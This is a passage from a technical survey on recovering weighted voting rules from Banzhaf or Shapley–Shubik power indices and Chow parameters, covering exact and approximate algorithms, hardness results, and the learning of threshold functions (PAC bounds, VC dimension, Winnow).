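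The threshold-function version of the problem allows negative weights, but this makes no difference for the Banzhaf index. Flipping a voter's yes and no votes only changes the sign of that voter's Chow parameter. So one can replace every negative parameter with its absolute value, find a voting game with those parameters, and flip the same voters back. A method that works for voting games therefore works for all threshold functions. This fails for the Shapley–Shubik index, because flipping one voter can change everyone else's index.

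The engineers' version of the problem also includes the average outcome c₀. Without it, the Banzhaf indices may not identify the game. With two voters, for example, the rules "both must agree" and "either is enough" give each voter an index of 1/2. Voting theorists often specify the quota instead of c₀.

Many targets have no exact solution, because there are only finitely many games for a given number of voters. Suppose three voters should have Shapley–Shubik indices of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The nearest possible index vectors are (1/2, 1/2, 0), (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), all equally far from the target. Some papers therefore look for the game closest to a target, while others assume the target comes from an actual rule and try to recover that rule.

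### Exact methods

De Keijzer, Klos and Zhang find the closest game by calculating the indices of every weighted voting game and keeping the best match. This becomes impractical at about ten voters because there are too many games to list. Kurz uses integer linear programming to find the game with the smallest total absolute error. Diakonikolas, Pavlou and colleagues report in *Efficient Approximation Algorithms for the Inverse Semivalue Problem* (2022) that Kurz's method takes 55 minutes even for simple cases with 15 voters.

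A faster exact method works if the target is known to be the Chow parameters of a threshold function. *Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem* describes a linear program with one unknown for each of the 2ⁿ vote patterns. Each unknown represents the outcome on its pattern and can be any number from −1 to 1. The program's n + 1 equations require the solution's Chow parameters to equal the given ones. By the same proof, Chow's theorem also holds when the function being compared with the threshold function can take values between −1 and 1, so the only solution is the truth table of the hidden rule. Another linear program then finds the weights. With 15 voters, the truth table has 32,768 entries.

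For example, if c₀ = 0 and the other parameters are 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2, the only solution is the earlier rule x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1. If the parameters come from a voting game, one can also require the weights to be non-negative, because every voting game has a representation with non-negative weights. The method can fail if no threshold function has the given parameters. For instance, when the parameters are all zero, the first program has infinitely many solutions.

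Other researchers have proposed heuristics that adjust the weights, recalculate the indices and repeat. Diakonikolas and colleagues say that one of these, by Aziz, Paterson and Leech, can settle far from the best answer even on simple inputs.

### Approximating a rule in polynomial time

Even checking a proposed answer exactly is hard, because c₀ encodes the number of winning coalitions, and counting them is complete for #P, the class of problems that ask how many solutions there are. O'Donnell and Servedio therefore look for a threshold function that disagrees with the hidden one on at most a fraction ε of vote patterns. Their method relies on two results.

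The *Chow distance* between two functions is the Euclidean distance between their lists of Chow parameters. A short calculation shows that if the functions disagree on a share d of patterns, their Chow distance is at most 2√d. Bounding the disagreement by the Chow distance is much harder. O'Donnell and Servedio prove that if a threshold function and any other Boolean function have Chow distance x, they disagree on at most about 1/√(log(1/x)) of the patterns, up to logarithmic factors. Unlike earlier bounds of this kind, this one does not weaken as the number of voters grows. It is still weak, because ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it requires a Chow distance of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to ensure that the functions disagree on at most 10% of patterns.

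Chow's proof doesn't give such a bound directly, because a disagreement barely affects the parameters if the weighted sum is close to the threshold. Suppose voters 1 and 2 have weight 10,002 each, another 10,000 voters have weight 1, and the threshold for the margin is zero. Half the time voters 1 and 2 cancel out, and the margin is then typically about 100, which is less than 1% of the length of the weight vector (about 14,145).

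O'Donnell and Servedio deal with this by changing the rule slightly. If voters 1 and 2 have weight 200 instead, a typical margin of 100 is a third of the weight vector's new length, 300. The outcome changes only when voters 1 and 2 agree and the others outvote their combined 400, which happens in about one pattern in 60,000. They prove that every threshold function is similarly close to one whose margins are rarely small.

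O'Donnell and Servedio also prove that every threshold function is close to one in which all but a few voters have their Chow parameters as weights, and the number of exceptions depends only on ε. When no voter dominates, the total of the others' votes is roughly normally distributed. A voter is pivotal when this total falls in an interval whose width is proportional to the voter's weight, so the voter's power index is roughly proportional to that weight. Engineers had used the parameters as weights since the early 1960s without a proof that it worked.

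The algorithm has four steps:

1. Separate the voters whose given parameters exceed a cutoff, the "head", from the rest, the "tail". The squares of the Chow parameters add up to at most 1, so with a cutoff of 0.1, for example, the head has at most about 100 voters.
2. List all threshold functions in which only head voters matter.
3. Add to the list the functions in which the tail voters' weights are proportional to their given parameters and the head voters' weights are any combination from a finite grid.
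4. Estimate each listed function's Chow parameters by sampling random votes, and output one whose parameters are close to the given ones.

The theorem about using Chow parameters as weights implies that at least one function on the list is close to the hidden rule. Its Chow distance from the hidden rule is therefore small, so it passes the test in step 4. Any function that passes has a small Chow distance from the hidden rule, so it must be close to that rule.

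For a fixed ε, the running time grows only slightly faster than n², but it is doubly exponential in 1/ε². For ε = 0.1, this factor is about 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, even ignoring constants, so the result is purely theoretical.

### Learning from one visible vote per ballot

Ben-David and Dichterman introduced the "restricted focus of attention" model to study learners who see only part of each example. In a committee, for instance, an observer might learn whether each proposal passed but see only one member's vote, choosing that member before each ballot.

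If the members vote independently by fair coin tosses, an observer who sees only one member's vote and the outcome on each ballot can estimate every Chow parameter. To estimate cᵢ, the observer codes member i's vote and the outcome as +1 or −1, multiplies them, and averages the products over many ballots. Ten thousand ballots give a standard error of at most 0.01. By Chow's theorem, the estimates contain enough information to recover the rule.

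Birkendorf and colleagues observed that approximating a threshold function from its Chow parameters is equivalent to learning it in this way, and asked whether an efficient algorithm exists. O'Donnell and Servedio gave the first one. The errors in the individual estimates add up, so keeping the Chow distance fixed requires a number of ballots per member proportional to n, and a total proportional to n².

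The assumption of random votes is essential because Birkendorf and colleagues showed that the task is impossible if the votes can follow any distribution. Real committee members often vote alike, so applying the method to voting records could give the wrong rule.

### Correcting the weights step by step

*Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem* replaces the search over candidates with a loop that repeatedly corrects one set of weights. It starts from the fact that the linear function c₀ + c₁s₁ + … + cₙsₙ has exactly the required Chow parameters. But its values are usually not −1 or +1. For x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1, the linear function is (s₁ + s₂ − s₃)/2, whose values are ±1/2 and ±3/2. The algorithm therefore clips the sum, replacing values above 1 by 1 and values below −1 by −1. Clipping changes the parameters, so the algorithm corrects the weights as follows:

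1. Start with all weights and the constant term equal to zero.
2. Estimate the Chow parameters of the clipped sum from random votes.
3. If they are close enough to the target, stop and use the sign of the sum as the rule.
4. Otherwise add half of the difference between the target and the estimates to the weights and the constant term, and return to step 2.

In the example, the estimates are zero in the first round, so the new weights are 1/4, 1/4 and −1/4. The sign of the weighted sum already gives the correct rule, with a negative third weight. With exact estimates, further rounds would move the weights towards 1, 1 and −1.

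To show that the loop always ends, let F be the hidden rule, g* the sum before clipping and g the sum after clipping. The average of

(F − g)² + 2(F − g)(g − g*)

over all vote patterns is 1 at the start. It is never negative, because when clipping changes the sum, F − g and g − g* cannot have opposite signs. If x is the error in the given parameters, each correction lowers the average by at least 2x², so there can be at most 1/(2x²) corrections.

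The paper also proves a stronger bound on how often two functions can disagree if their Chow distance is small. Ignoring constants, a Chow distance of about 2⁻³⁷ is enough to limit disagreement to 10%, whereas the earlier bound required 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The new bound also covers functions with values between −1 and 1, so it applies to the clipped sum.

The running time is about n² · (1/ε)^(O(log²(1/ε))), and the same bound holds for learners who see only one vote per ballot. If the hidden rule has integer weights that are at most polynomial in n, the running time is polynomial in n and 1/ε.

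The algorithm also shows that every threshold function is within ε of one with whole-number weights of at most about √n · (1/ε)^(O(log²(1/ε))). Exact representations can need much larger weights, as Håstad's rule does.

### Shapley–Shubik targets

De and colleagues adapted the approach to the Shapley–Shubik index, which depends on correlations under a distribution in which the votes are not independent. They had to prove that weighted sums rarely fall close to the threshold under this distribution. To do so, they treated it as a mixture of simpler distributions in which voters independently vote yes with the same probability p.

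The result applies to rules whose margin threshold θ has absolute value at most (1 − η) times the total weight, where η is a small constant. For a voting game with η = 1/1000, the quota must be between 0.05% and 99.95% of the total weight. If some monotone rule of this kind has indices very close to the target, the algorithm finds a threshold function whose indices are within ε of that rule's. For any fixed ε, it runs in time polynomial in n, with an exponent that does not depend on ε.

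The paper justifies the condition on the grounds that more extreme rules usually make proposals almost certain to pass or almost certain to fail. That is true when voters toss fair coins, but the Shapley–Shubik index is not based on such votes. A unanimity rule for n voters passes a proposal under only one vote pattern, yet it gives each voter an index of 1/n, as simple majority does.

When the hidden rule has small whole-number weights, the algorithm achieves an error of n^(−1/8) in polynomial time, where n is the number of voters. This error is small only when n is very large. On a scale where the indices add up to 2, it is 1/2 for 256 voters and 0.1 for 100 million.

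### The indices and the quota determine the game

Shapley–Shubik indices identify a game only when the quota, as a share of the total weight, is also known. *On the Complexity of the Inverse Semivalue Problem for Weighted Voting Games* proves that the indices and this quota are enough to identify the game for every *regular* semivalue, meaning one that gives positive weight to coalitions of every size.

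The proof starts by splitting voter i's index under a rule F into two parts:

φᵢ(F) = ¼ Σ μ(s) · F(s) · sᵢ + b(F).

The sum runs over all vote patterns s. For a pattern with k yes votes, μ(s) = pₖ + pₖ₋₁, where pₖ is the semivalue's weight for coalitions of k members and p₋₁ = pₙ = 0. The term b(F) is the same for every voter.

Now suppose that F has weights w₁, …, wₙ and G has weights v₁, …, vₙ, with the same total weight, the same threshold θ and the same indices. Multiply φᵢ(F) − φᵢ(G), which is zero, by wᵢ − vᵢ, and add over all voters. Since the total weights are equal, the b terms cancel, leaving

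Σ μ(s) · (F(s) − G(s)) · (w·s − v·s) = 0,

where w·s and v·s are the weighted sums. If F passes a proposal and G rejects it, then w·s is at least θ and v·s is below θ, so both brackets are positive. If G passes it and F rejects it, both are negative. Every disagreement therefore adds a positive amount to the sum. Since the sum is zero, F and G never disagree.

For example, if three voters have equal Shapley–Shubik indices and the quota is 60% of the total weight, only majority rule is possible. Unanimity would require every pair to hold less than 60%, but the three pairs' shares add up to 200%, so at least one pair holds two-thirds or more. If any single voter could win alone, each would need at least 60%, which is impossible because the three voters' shares add up to 100%.

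### Why a fast exact method is unlikely

The same paper proves that no efficient exact algorithm exists unless the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses. This hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes that starts with P, NP and coNP, and most complexity theorists believe it does not collapse. The result holds for the Banzhaf index, the Shapley–Shubik index and every semivalue that gives positive weight to coalitions of some medium size.

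The proof begins with threshold functions that have negative weights and threshold zero. Given positive whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ with total A, n voters have these numbers as weights and two extra voters each have weight −A/2, so the weights add up to zero. When the extra voters disagree, their weights cancel, and the weighted sum is zero exactly when the numbers split into two groups with equal sums. When they agree, the sum is zero only if everyone votes alike. The number of ties therefore gives the number of equal splits, which is #P-hard to compute.

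Next, the proof shows that one can count ties by calculating average absolute values of weighted sums. It moves a₁ slightly up, then slightly down, adjusting the extra voters' weights to keep the total at zero. A sum of 3 might become 2.75 and 3.25, which still average 3. But a tie becomes 0.25 in absolute value both times, unless everyone votes alike. One can therefore calculate how often ties occur from the averages under the changed weights.

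The connection with power indices comes from the formula for φᵢ. Multiply the index of each of the n + 2 voters by that voter's weight in the list a = (a₁, …, aₙ, −A/2, −A/2), then add:

Σ aᵢφᵢ(F) = ¼ Σ μ(s) · F(s) · (a·s) + b(F) · Σ aᵢ.

The last term vanishes because the weights add up to zero, which could not happen if they were all positive. Since F(s) is 1 or −1, the remaining sum is at most ¼ Σ μ(s) · |a·s|. It equals this bound when F(s) is the sign of a·s, a rule in the class under consideration. So finding the largest possible value of Σ aᵢφᵢ is as hard as counting equal splits.

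If one could efficiently check whether a given rule has given indices, one could also solve this maximization problem with a few extra steps up the polynomial hierarchy. Every point in the convex hull of the index vectors is a weighted average of at most n + 3 of them, so listing those vectors and the rules that produce them proves that the point belongs to the hull. The ellipsoid method then uses a membership test for the hull to find the maximum. Checking indices must therefore be hard for these rules with two negative weights.

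The proof returns to voting games by changing the two negative weights to A/2 and keeping the threshold at zero. This lowers each ordinary voter's index by pₙ₊₁ − pₙ₋₁, which does not depend on the numbers a₁, …, aₙ. When the two extra voters disagree, an ordinary voter is pivotal in the same situations before and after the change. When they agree, an ordinary voter is pivotal only if all the other ordinary voters vote yes and the extra voters both vote yes (before the change) or both vote no (after it). The coalition of other yes voters therefore has n + 1 members before the change and n − 1 after.

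For two ordinary voters of weight 1 and two extra voters of weight −1, the Shapley–Shubik indices are 5/12, 5/12, −5/12 and −5/12. Making all the weights positive changes each index to 1/4. Because these changes are known in advance, checking the indices of voting games is at least as hard as checking them for rules with the two negative weights.

For the last step of the proof, suppose an efficient exact algorithm could solve the inverse problem. We could then check whether a given game has certain indices by running the algorithm on those indices and the game's quota. If it finds no game, the answer is no. If it finds one, the uniqueness theorem implies that the answer is yes exactly when the two games are the same, which is a coNP question. Checking would then be easy enough to collapse the polynomial hierarchy. This hardness result does not rule out approximations, or exact methods that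 work well for small numbers of voters.

### Gradient descent and its results

Diakonikolas and colleagues formulate the approximate problem as minimizing a convex function. For Banzhaf targets c₁, …, cₙ and a margin threshold of zero, the function is the average of q(w·s) over all vote patterns, minus (w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ), where q(a) is (1 + a²)/2 if a is between −1 and 1, and |a| otherwise. Its slope with respect to wᵢ is voter i's Chow parameter for the clipped sum minus the target cᵢ, so gradient descent adjusts each weight in proportion to the error in that voter's index. With a step size of one half, this is the same correction as in the 2012 loop, except that the threshold stays fixed.

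Other semivalues are harder because the votes in the corresponding distribution are correlated. The function being minimized can be about n times steeper when all weights rise or fall together than in other directions, so ordinary gradient descent has to take small steps. Searching separately along the steep direction and using gradient descent for the rest reduces the running time's growth from at least n³ to about n². For semivalues other than Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik, this method comes without a proof that the final rule's indices stay close to those of the clipped sum.

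They tested simplified versions on a laptop, with 20,000 steps per run. The targets came from majority games with random, exponential or polynomial weights, so each had an exact solution. The average Banzhaf error, measured as Euclidean distance, rose from 0.005 for 30 voters to 0.012 for 230. Runs took from 1.7 seconds for 30 voters to 7.8 seconds for 390. The errors are estimates with a tolerance of 0.01, so the 0.005 for 30 voters mainly means that the true error was small. If no voter dominates, the vector of Banzhaf indices has length about 0.8, so an error of 0.012 is about 1.5% of that length.

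| Actual voting body | Voters | Banzhaf error |
|---|---|---|
| EU Council, Treaty of Nice weights | 27 | 0.0069 |
| US Electoral College, 1990 census | 51 | 0.0075 |
| International Monetary Fund, 2015 | 188 | 0.0166 |
| International Monetary Fund, 2016 | 188 | 0.0282 |
| International Monetary Fund, 2019 | 189 | 0.0159 |

The Shapley–Shubik errors were larger, rising from about 0.02 for 30 voters to about 0.07 for 390. The paper describes these errors as small, but the indices are also small when there are many voters. If 390 voters have weights spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the vector of indices has length only about 0.12 on the paper's scale, so an error of 0.07 would be more than half that length.

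Treating the steep direction separately helped mainly when there were many voters. Plain gradient descent was more accurate on 123 of the 224 artificial targets, but the specialized version was more accurate on 91 of the 154 that had at least 130 voters. The specialized version also reduced the error by about 10% for the Shapley–Shubik indices of the International Monetary Fund.

These experiments test whether the method can recover weights from the indices of an existing game. A constitutional designer who starts from square roots of populations might have a target that no game achieves, and the experiments don't show how well the method would work in that case.

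### When some of the indices are missing

All of these methods need a target for every voter. Bennett and colleagues study the case where only some voters have targets and the others may have any index. For a fixed error ε, their algorithm runs in polynomial time for Chow parameters and in quasi-polynomial time for Shapley–Shubik indices, meaning that the exponent grows like a power of log n.

The Chow version is simplest when no voter's weight dominates. Each Chow parameter is then close to a constant times the voter's weight, and the constant depends only on the threshold. The algorithm tries many thresholds. For each one, it divides each known parameter by the constant to get that voter's weight, then splits the remaining sum of squared weights equally among the other voters. It estimates the indices of each resulting rule and keeps the rule whose indices best match the targets.

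If a few voters dominate, the algorithm has to guess more. If the weights fall so quickly that a limited number of voters almost always decide the outcome, the algorithm can try every threshold function of those voters.

### Which methods return a voting game

Most of these papers mention voting as an application, but few of them require the output to have non-negative weights:

| Method | Target | Output weights |
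|---|---|---|
| Kurz; de Keijzer and colleagues | any list of indices | non-negative |
| O'Donnell and Servedio | Chow parameters of a threshold function, possibly with errors | any sign |
| *Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem* | the same | any sign |
| De and colleagues | close to the indices of a monotone threshold function with a moderate quota | any sign |
| *On the Complexity of the Inverse Semivalue Problem for Weighted Voting Games* (hardness result) | any list of indices, with a quota | non-negative |
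| Diakonikolas and colleagues | indices of a threshold function with a known threshold | any sign |
| Bennett and colleagues | some of the indices of a threshold function | any sign |

The omission is harmless if the output's indices match the target exactly. Under a regular semivalue, a voter with negative weight has a negative index unless the voter is null. If all the target indices are non-negative and at least one is positive, every voter with a negative weight in the output must be null, and setting those weights to zero gives a voting game.

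If the allowed error is ε, a voter whose target index is below ε may get a negative weight that affects outcomes. For example, if Luxembourg's target is zero and ε = 0.01, a rule that gives it an index of −0.005 is acceptable. This is a minor problem for the Banzhaf results with 230 voters, where a typical index is about 0.05 and the average error was 0.012. In the Shapley–Shubik experiments with 390 voters, the average index is about 0.005 and the error was 0.07, so judging by the error bound alone, almost any voter could have a negative weight. Anyone who needs a voting game then has to correct any negative weights.

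## Learning an unknown voting rule from examples

A committee may publish neither its members' weights nor their power indices, but its minutes may record who supported each proposal and whether it passed. An observer can try to work out the voting rule from this record. If the recorded coalitions are random, knowing that no weight is negative hardly helps. But if the observer can choose which coalitions to ask about, knowing this can reduce the number of questions for a committee of n members from about 2ⁿ to fewer than 2n.

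### How many examples are enough

Balcan, Procaccia and Zick (2015), in *Learning Cooperative Games*, use the standard model of learning from labelled examples, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The learner sees coalitions drawn independently from an unknown distribution, each labelled with its outcome. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a rule that is wrong on less than a fraction ε of coalitions from that distribution.

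For a finite class C of rules, any rule in C that fits enough examples will do. A rule with an error of ε or more fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). Adding this up over the class, the chance that any such rule fits all the examples is at most |C| · e^(−εm). This is no more than δ when

m ≥ (1/ε) · ln(|C|/δ).

By the earlier count for 100 voters, log₂|C| is about 9,476 for threshold functions and 100 less for weighted voting games. With ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives about 131,400 examples for weights of any sign and 130,000 for non-negative weights, which is about 1% fewer.

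### The VC dimension

When the inputs are real numbers, the class contains infinitely many rules, so counting them does not work. Learning theorists instead use the idea of shattering. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, some rule in the class produces those labels. The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For a given ε and δ, the number of examples a learner needs is roughly proportional to the VC dimension.

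*Theorem.* On n real inputs, the VC dimension of threshold functions is n + 1. With non-negative weights it is n.

The lower bounds use the n unit vectors, which represent the coalitions {1}, …, {n}. Any chosen group of these coalitions wins and the others lose if the chosen voters have weight 1, everyone else has weight 0, and the threshold is 1/2. The empty coalition also loses under this rule. If negative weights are allowed, it can be made to win without changing the other outcomes by giving the chosen voters weight 0 and the others weight −1, with threshold −1/2.

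The upper bound of n + 1 is a version of Radon's theorem. For n + 2 points x₁, …, xₙ₊₂, look for numbers λⱼ, not all zero, with

Σ λⱼxⱼ = 0 and Σ λⱼ = 0.

These are n + 1 equations in n + 2 unknowns, so a nonzero solution exists. We label a point yes if its λⱼ is positive and no otherwise. If weights w and a threshold t produced these labels, Σ λⱼ(w·xⱼ − t) would be positive, because no term would be negative and the terms with negative λⱼ would be strictly positive. But the two equations make the sum zero, so no weights and threshold can produce these labels.

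With non-negative weights, n + 1 points are already too many. Add an unknown μ, multiplied by the vector (1, …, 1), and solve

Σ λⱼxⱼ + μ(1, …, 1) = 0 and Σ λⱼ = 0.

There are again n + 1 equations and n + 2 unknowns. The λⱼ cannot all be zero, since μ would then be zero too, and we can make μ at least zero by reversing all the signs if necessary. If we label the points as before, Σ λⱼ(w·xⱼ − t) must again be positive. But it equals −μ(w₁ + … + wₙ), which is not positive when the weights are non-negative.

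In *On the Classification Capability of Sign-Constrained Perceptrons*, Legenstein and Maass (2008) prove the same bound for any fixed choice of signs by a different argument. Suppose non-negative weights could shatter n + 1 points. One could then add a point so far out in the positive direction that every rule used in the shattering labels it yes. Reversing the signs of a rule's weights and threshold reverses all its labels, including the one for the new point. Weights of any sign could therefore shatter n + 2 points, which is impossible.

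Knowing that a rule has weights helps a learner much more than knowing their signs. Monotone rules shatter the coalitions with exactly half the voters, because none of these coalitions contains another and so monotonicity doesn't restrict their labels. For 100 voters there are about 10²⁹ such coalitions. Balcan and colleagues credit Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006) with showing that learning an arbitrary simple game takes exponentially many examples. If all coalitions are equally likely, *Agnostic proper learning of monotone functions* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2023) shows that only about 2^(√n/ε) examples are needed, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, which is close to the best possible.

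### Finding weights that fit

The linear program for recognizing weighted voting games can also find weights that fit a record if the recorded coalitions replace the minimal winning and maximal losing ones. Dropping its n conditions wᵢ ≥ 0 allows negative weights. Alman, Patel and Servedio (2026), in *Learning Functions of Halfspaces*, credit Blumer and colleagues (1989) with showing that linear programming makes threshold functions learnable in polynomial time under every distribution.

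If the record comes from a weighted voting game, both versions of the program have a solution, but the version without sign conditions may return a rule that isn't monotone. For example, if the record shows only that {1} wins and {2} loses, the rule x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 fits it, but {1, 2} loses under this rule. One can also exclude constant rules by adding two examples that hold in every simple game: the empty coalition loses, and the coalition of all voters wins.

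When no non-negative weights fit the record, it contains a proof of this: a list of winning coalitions and an equally long list of losing ones, possibly with repeats, in which each voter appears at least as often in the losing list as in the winning list. If negative weights are also allowed, the proof must be an exact trade, in which each voter appears equally often in both lists, as in the test for trade robustness.

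### Repairing a rule after learning it

Some learning methods take no account of signs. If votes are independent fair coin tosses, one can correct their output afterwards.

*Repair lemma.* Let g be a monotone rule and f a threshold function, with votes coded as −1 and +1. Suppose the votes are independent and each is equally likely to be −1 or +1. Then replacing the negative weights of f by their absolute values, with the threshold unchanged, gives a rule that disagrees with g no more often than f does.

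For the proof, we change one negative weight at a time, say voter i's. By the flipping lemma, the new rule gives the outcome that f gives when i's vote is reversed. Fix everyone else's votes and compare the outcomes for i's no and i's yes. If f gives the same outcome for both, nothing changes. Otherwise f passes the proposal when i votes no and rejects it when i votes yes, and the repair exchanges these two outcomes. Since g is monotone, there are three cases:

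| Outcome under g when i votes no, then yes | Disagreements before repair | Disagreements after repair |
|---|---|---|
| fails, fails | 1 | 1 |
| passes, passes | 1 | 1 |
| fails, passes | 2 | 0 |

The two vote patterns are equally likely, so the error never rises. It falls by exactly the probability that voter i is pivotal under both rules.

The lemma is a special case of the fact, in *Directed Isoperimetric Theorems for Boolean Functions on the Hypergrid* (2022), that sorting two Boolean functions along the same input never increases the distance between them. Sorting a function along an input means rearranging each pair of outputs so that a no comes before a yes. A monotone target is already sorted, and sorting a threshold function along an input with negative weight is the same as flipping that input.

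The choice of coding matters, as does the choice between absolute values and zeros. The table starts from the rule x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1 and gives the number of vote patterns, out of eight, on which each version disagrees with three possible targets:

| Learned or repaired rule | Target: majority | Target: both 1 and 2 | Target: 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| absolute values, −1/+1 threshold kept: [2; 1, 1, 1] | 0 | 2 | 2 |
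| negative weight dropped, −1/+1 threshold kept: [2; 1, 1, 0] | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| absolute values, 0/1 quota kept: [1; 1, 1, 1] | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Dropping the negative weight doubles the error for the last target. The error cannot more than double, because no monotone rule, including the target, is closer to the learned rule than the rule without the negative weight. Keeping the 0/1 quota does not guarantee this limit, and here it raises the error from two patterns to five.

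With the lemma, fast methods for learning threshold functions from random votes can also be used to learn voting games. According to O'Donnell and Servedio, the best earlier method, linear programming, takes time of order n^4.5. Their method based on Chow parameters takes about n² for a fixed ε, which is close to the time needed to read the examples. A variant tolerates wrong entries in the record. Its error is at most a constant times a fixed power of the smallest error that any threshold function achieves, plus ε. These methods can return negative weights, but if the target is a voting game, taking absolute values removes them without increasing the error.

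### When the repair makes things worse

The proof needs two voting patterns that differ only in voter i's vote to be equally likely. Suppose voter 1 votes yes 90% of the time, the target rule never passes anything, and the learned rule passes a proposal exactly when voter 1 votes no. The learned rule is wrong 10% of the time. After the repair, it passes a proposal exactly when voter 1 votes yes, so it is wrong 90% of the time.

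The target here is a constant rule, but a simple game can behave almost like one. Suppose the target requires yes votes from both voters 1 and 2, and voter 2 independently votes yes only 1% of the time. The repair then raises the error from 10.9% to 89.1%.

Only the voters with negative weights have to vote yes or no with equal probability, independently of everyone else. The others may vote in any way, and may influence each other. Few members vote at random in real voting records, so it is safer to include the constraints wᵢ ≥ 0 in the linear program from the start.

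### Winnow

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, considers a learner who predicts the outcome of each proposal before hearing it, and counts the mistakes. Suppose a proposal passes exactly when at least one of k key voters supports it, and the learner does not know who they are. The *Winnow* algorithm works as follows:

1. Give each of the n voters weight 1.
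2. Predict that a proposal passes if its supporters' total weight is more than n/2.
3. If a proposal passes against the prediction, double its supporters' weights.
4. If a proposal fails against the prediction, set its supporters' weights to zero.

A key voter's weight never becomes zero, because a proposal with a key voter's support always passes. Each doubling raises the weight of at least one key voter, and only when that weight is at most n/2, so each key voter's weight doubles at most log₂ n times. There are therefore at most k log₂ n doublings. Each one adds at most n/2 to the total weight, which starts at n, and each step that sets weights to zero removes more than n/2. The number of such steps is thus at most the number of doublings plus two, and Winnow makes at most

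2k log₂ n + 2

mistakes. With 1,000 voters of whom three matter, this is 61. Littlestone's lower bound shows that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than 24.

A second version divides the weights by a constant factor instead of setting them to zero, which lets it learn rules that require at least r of k key voters. It makes at most 8r² + 5k + 14kr ln n mistakes. For both versions, the mistake bound grows only logarithmically with the number of null voters. Earlier algorithms adjusted weights by adding and subtracting, and in experiments by Hampson and Volper, one of them made mistakes in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs.

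Winnow updates its positive weights by multiplying them by positive numbers, so it cannot learn a negative weight directly. Littlestone solves this by giving the algorithm 2n inputs, each xᵢ and its complement 1 − xᵢ. By the flipping lemma, a positive weight on the complement acts as a negative weight on xᵢ. For rules with k key voters, doubling the number of inputs adds at most 2k mistakes.

An even more efficient method works for rules that pass a proposal if at least one of several key voters votes in a particular way, which may be yes for some and no for others. The learner predicts that every proposal passes until one fails. On that proposal, key voters whose yes would pass it must have voted no, and those whose no would pass it must have voted yes. From then on, the learner reverses the ballots of everyone who voted yes on the failed proposal and runs Winnow on the resulting ballots.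 Not knowing the signs of the weights adds only one mistake.

Winnow does badly when winning and losing totals are very close relative to their size, since its mistake bound can then grow exponentially with n. The *halving algorithm* avoids this by listing all the rules that fit the record so far and predicting whatever most of them predict, although the list would be too long to store in practice. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the list, so for 100 voters the algorithm makes at most 9,476 mistakes with weights of any sign and 9,376 with non-negative weights.

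### Random patterns and fixed signs

The *perceptron*, a simple model of a nerve cell, is a threshold function with adjustable weights. Connections between real nerve cells either excite or inhibit and usually do not switch between the two, so physicists and neuroscientists have studied perceptrons whose weights have fixed signs. A large perceptron with n weights can reproduce random labels on about 2n random patterns, but on only about n if the signs are fixed. Legenstein and Maass credit Amit, Campbell and Wong (1989) with showing this halving.

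This seems to conflict with the VC dimension, which falls only from n + 1 to n. A count of regions shows where the factor of two comes from. Set the threshold to zero and draw m patterns from a continuous distribution that treats plus and minus signs alike, such as the normal distribution. As in the count of threshold functions, each labelling corresponds to one region between hyperplanes in the space of weights, here m of them. Schläfli's bound is exact in this case and gives

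2 · [C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, n − 1)]

regions. As a share of all 2ᵐ labellings, this is the probability of getting at most n − 1 heads in m − 1 coin tosses, which is one half when m = 2n.

Adding the n hyperplanes wᵢ = 0 divides the space into 2ⁿ parts, one for each choice of signs. By symmetry, each part contains the same number of regions on average. With m + n hyperplanes instead of m, the expected share of labellings that non-negative weights can produce is the probability of at most n − 1 heads in m + n − 1 tosses of a fair coin, which is one half when m = n. The n sign conditions therefore use up as much capacity as n additional patterns.

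The VC dimension depends on the most favourable set of points, while storage capacity depends on typical ones. Legenstein and Maass show how much the choice of points matters for non-negative weights. With such weights, if one coalition in the chain {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on wins, so do all the later ones. A chain of m coalitions then has only m + 1 possible labellings, whereas weights of any sign can produce all 2ᵐ.

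Legenstein and Maass also prove that non-negative weights can shatter n linearly independent points exactly when some strictly positive weights give all the points the same total. The coalitions {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} meet this condition, because equal weights give them the same total. Most random sets do not. When Legenstein and Maass drew n points uniformly from the n-dimensional cube, the proportion that non-negative weights could shatter fell exponentially with n.

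Because non-negative weights have a lower capacity, a good fit with them is more informative. Suppose a committee of 100 has a record of 150 proposals whose outcomes were random. Going by the formulas, which are only approximate for yes/no votes, weights of mixed sign would fit the record almost every time, while non-negative weights would fit it less than once in a thousand. Finding non-negative weights that fit a record of this size is therefore evidence that the committee uses a weighted rule, whereas finding weights of mixed sign is almost no evidence.

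### Choosing the questions

Non-negative weights help a learner far more when it can ask whether particular coalitions win. *Learning Boolean Halfspaces with Small Weights from Membership Queries* (Abasi, Abdi and Bshouty, 2014) proves that n^(O(t)) questions are enough to identify a rule for n voters whose weights are whole numbers from 0 to t. Earlier work had shown that at least about nᵗ are necessary. If the weights can be −1, 0 or 1, the learner may need close to 2ⁿ questions, nearly as many as there are coalitions.

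When weights can be negative, a learner who asks whether particular coalitions win may need exponentially many questions. For any coalition S, consider the rule that gives members of S weight 1, gives everyone else weight −1, and sets the quota to the size of S. Only S itself reaches this quota. There are 2ⁿ such rules, one for each S, and each "no" answer rules out just one of them, so the learner may have to ask 2ⁿ − 1 questions. Each rule is unanimity with the votes of everyone outside S reversed, so the only difficulty is finding out whose votes are reversed.

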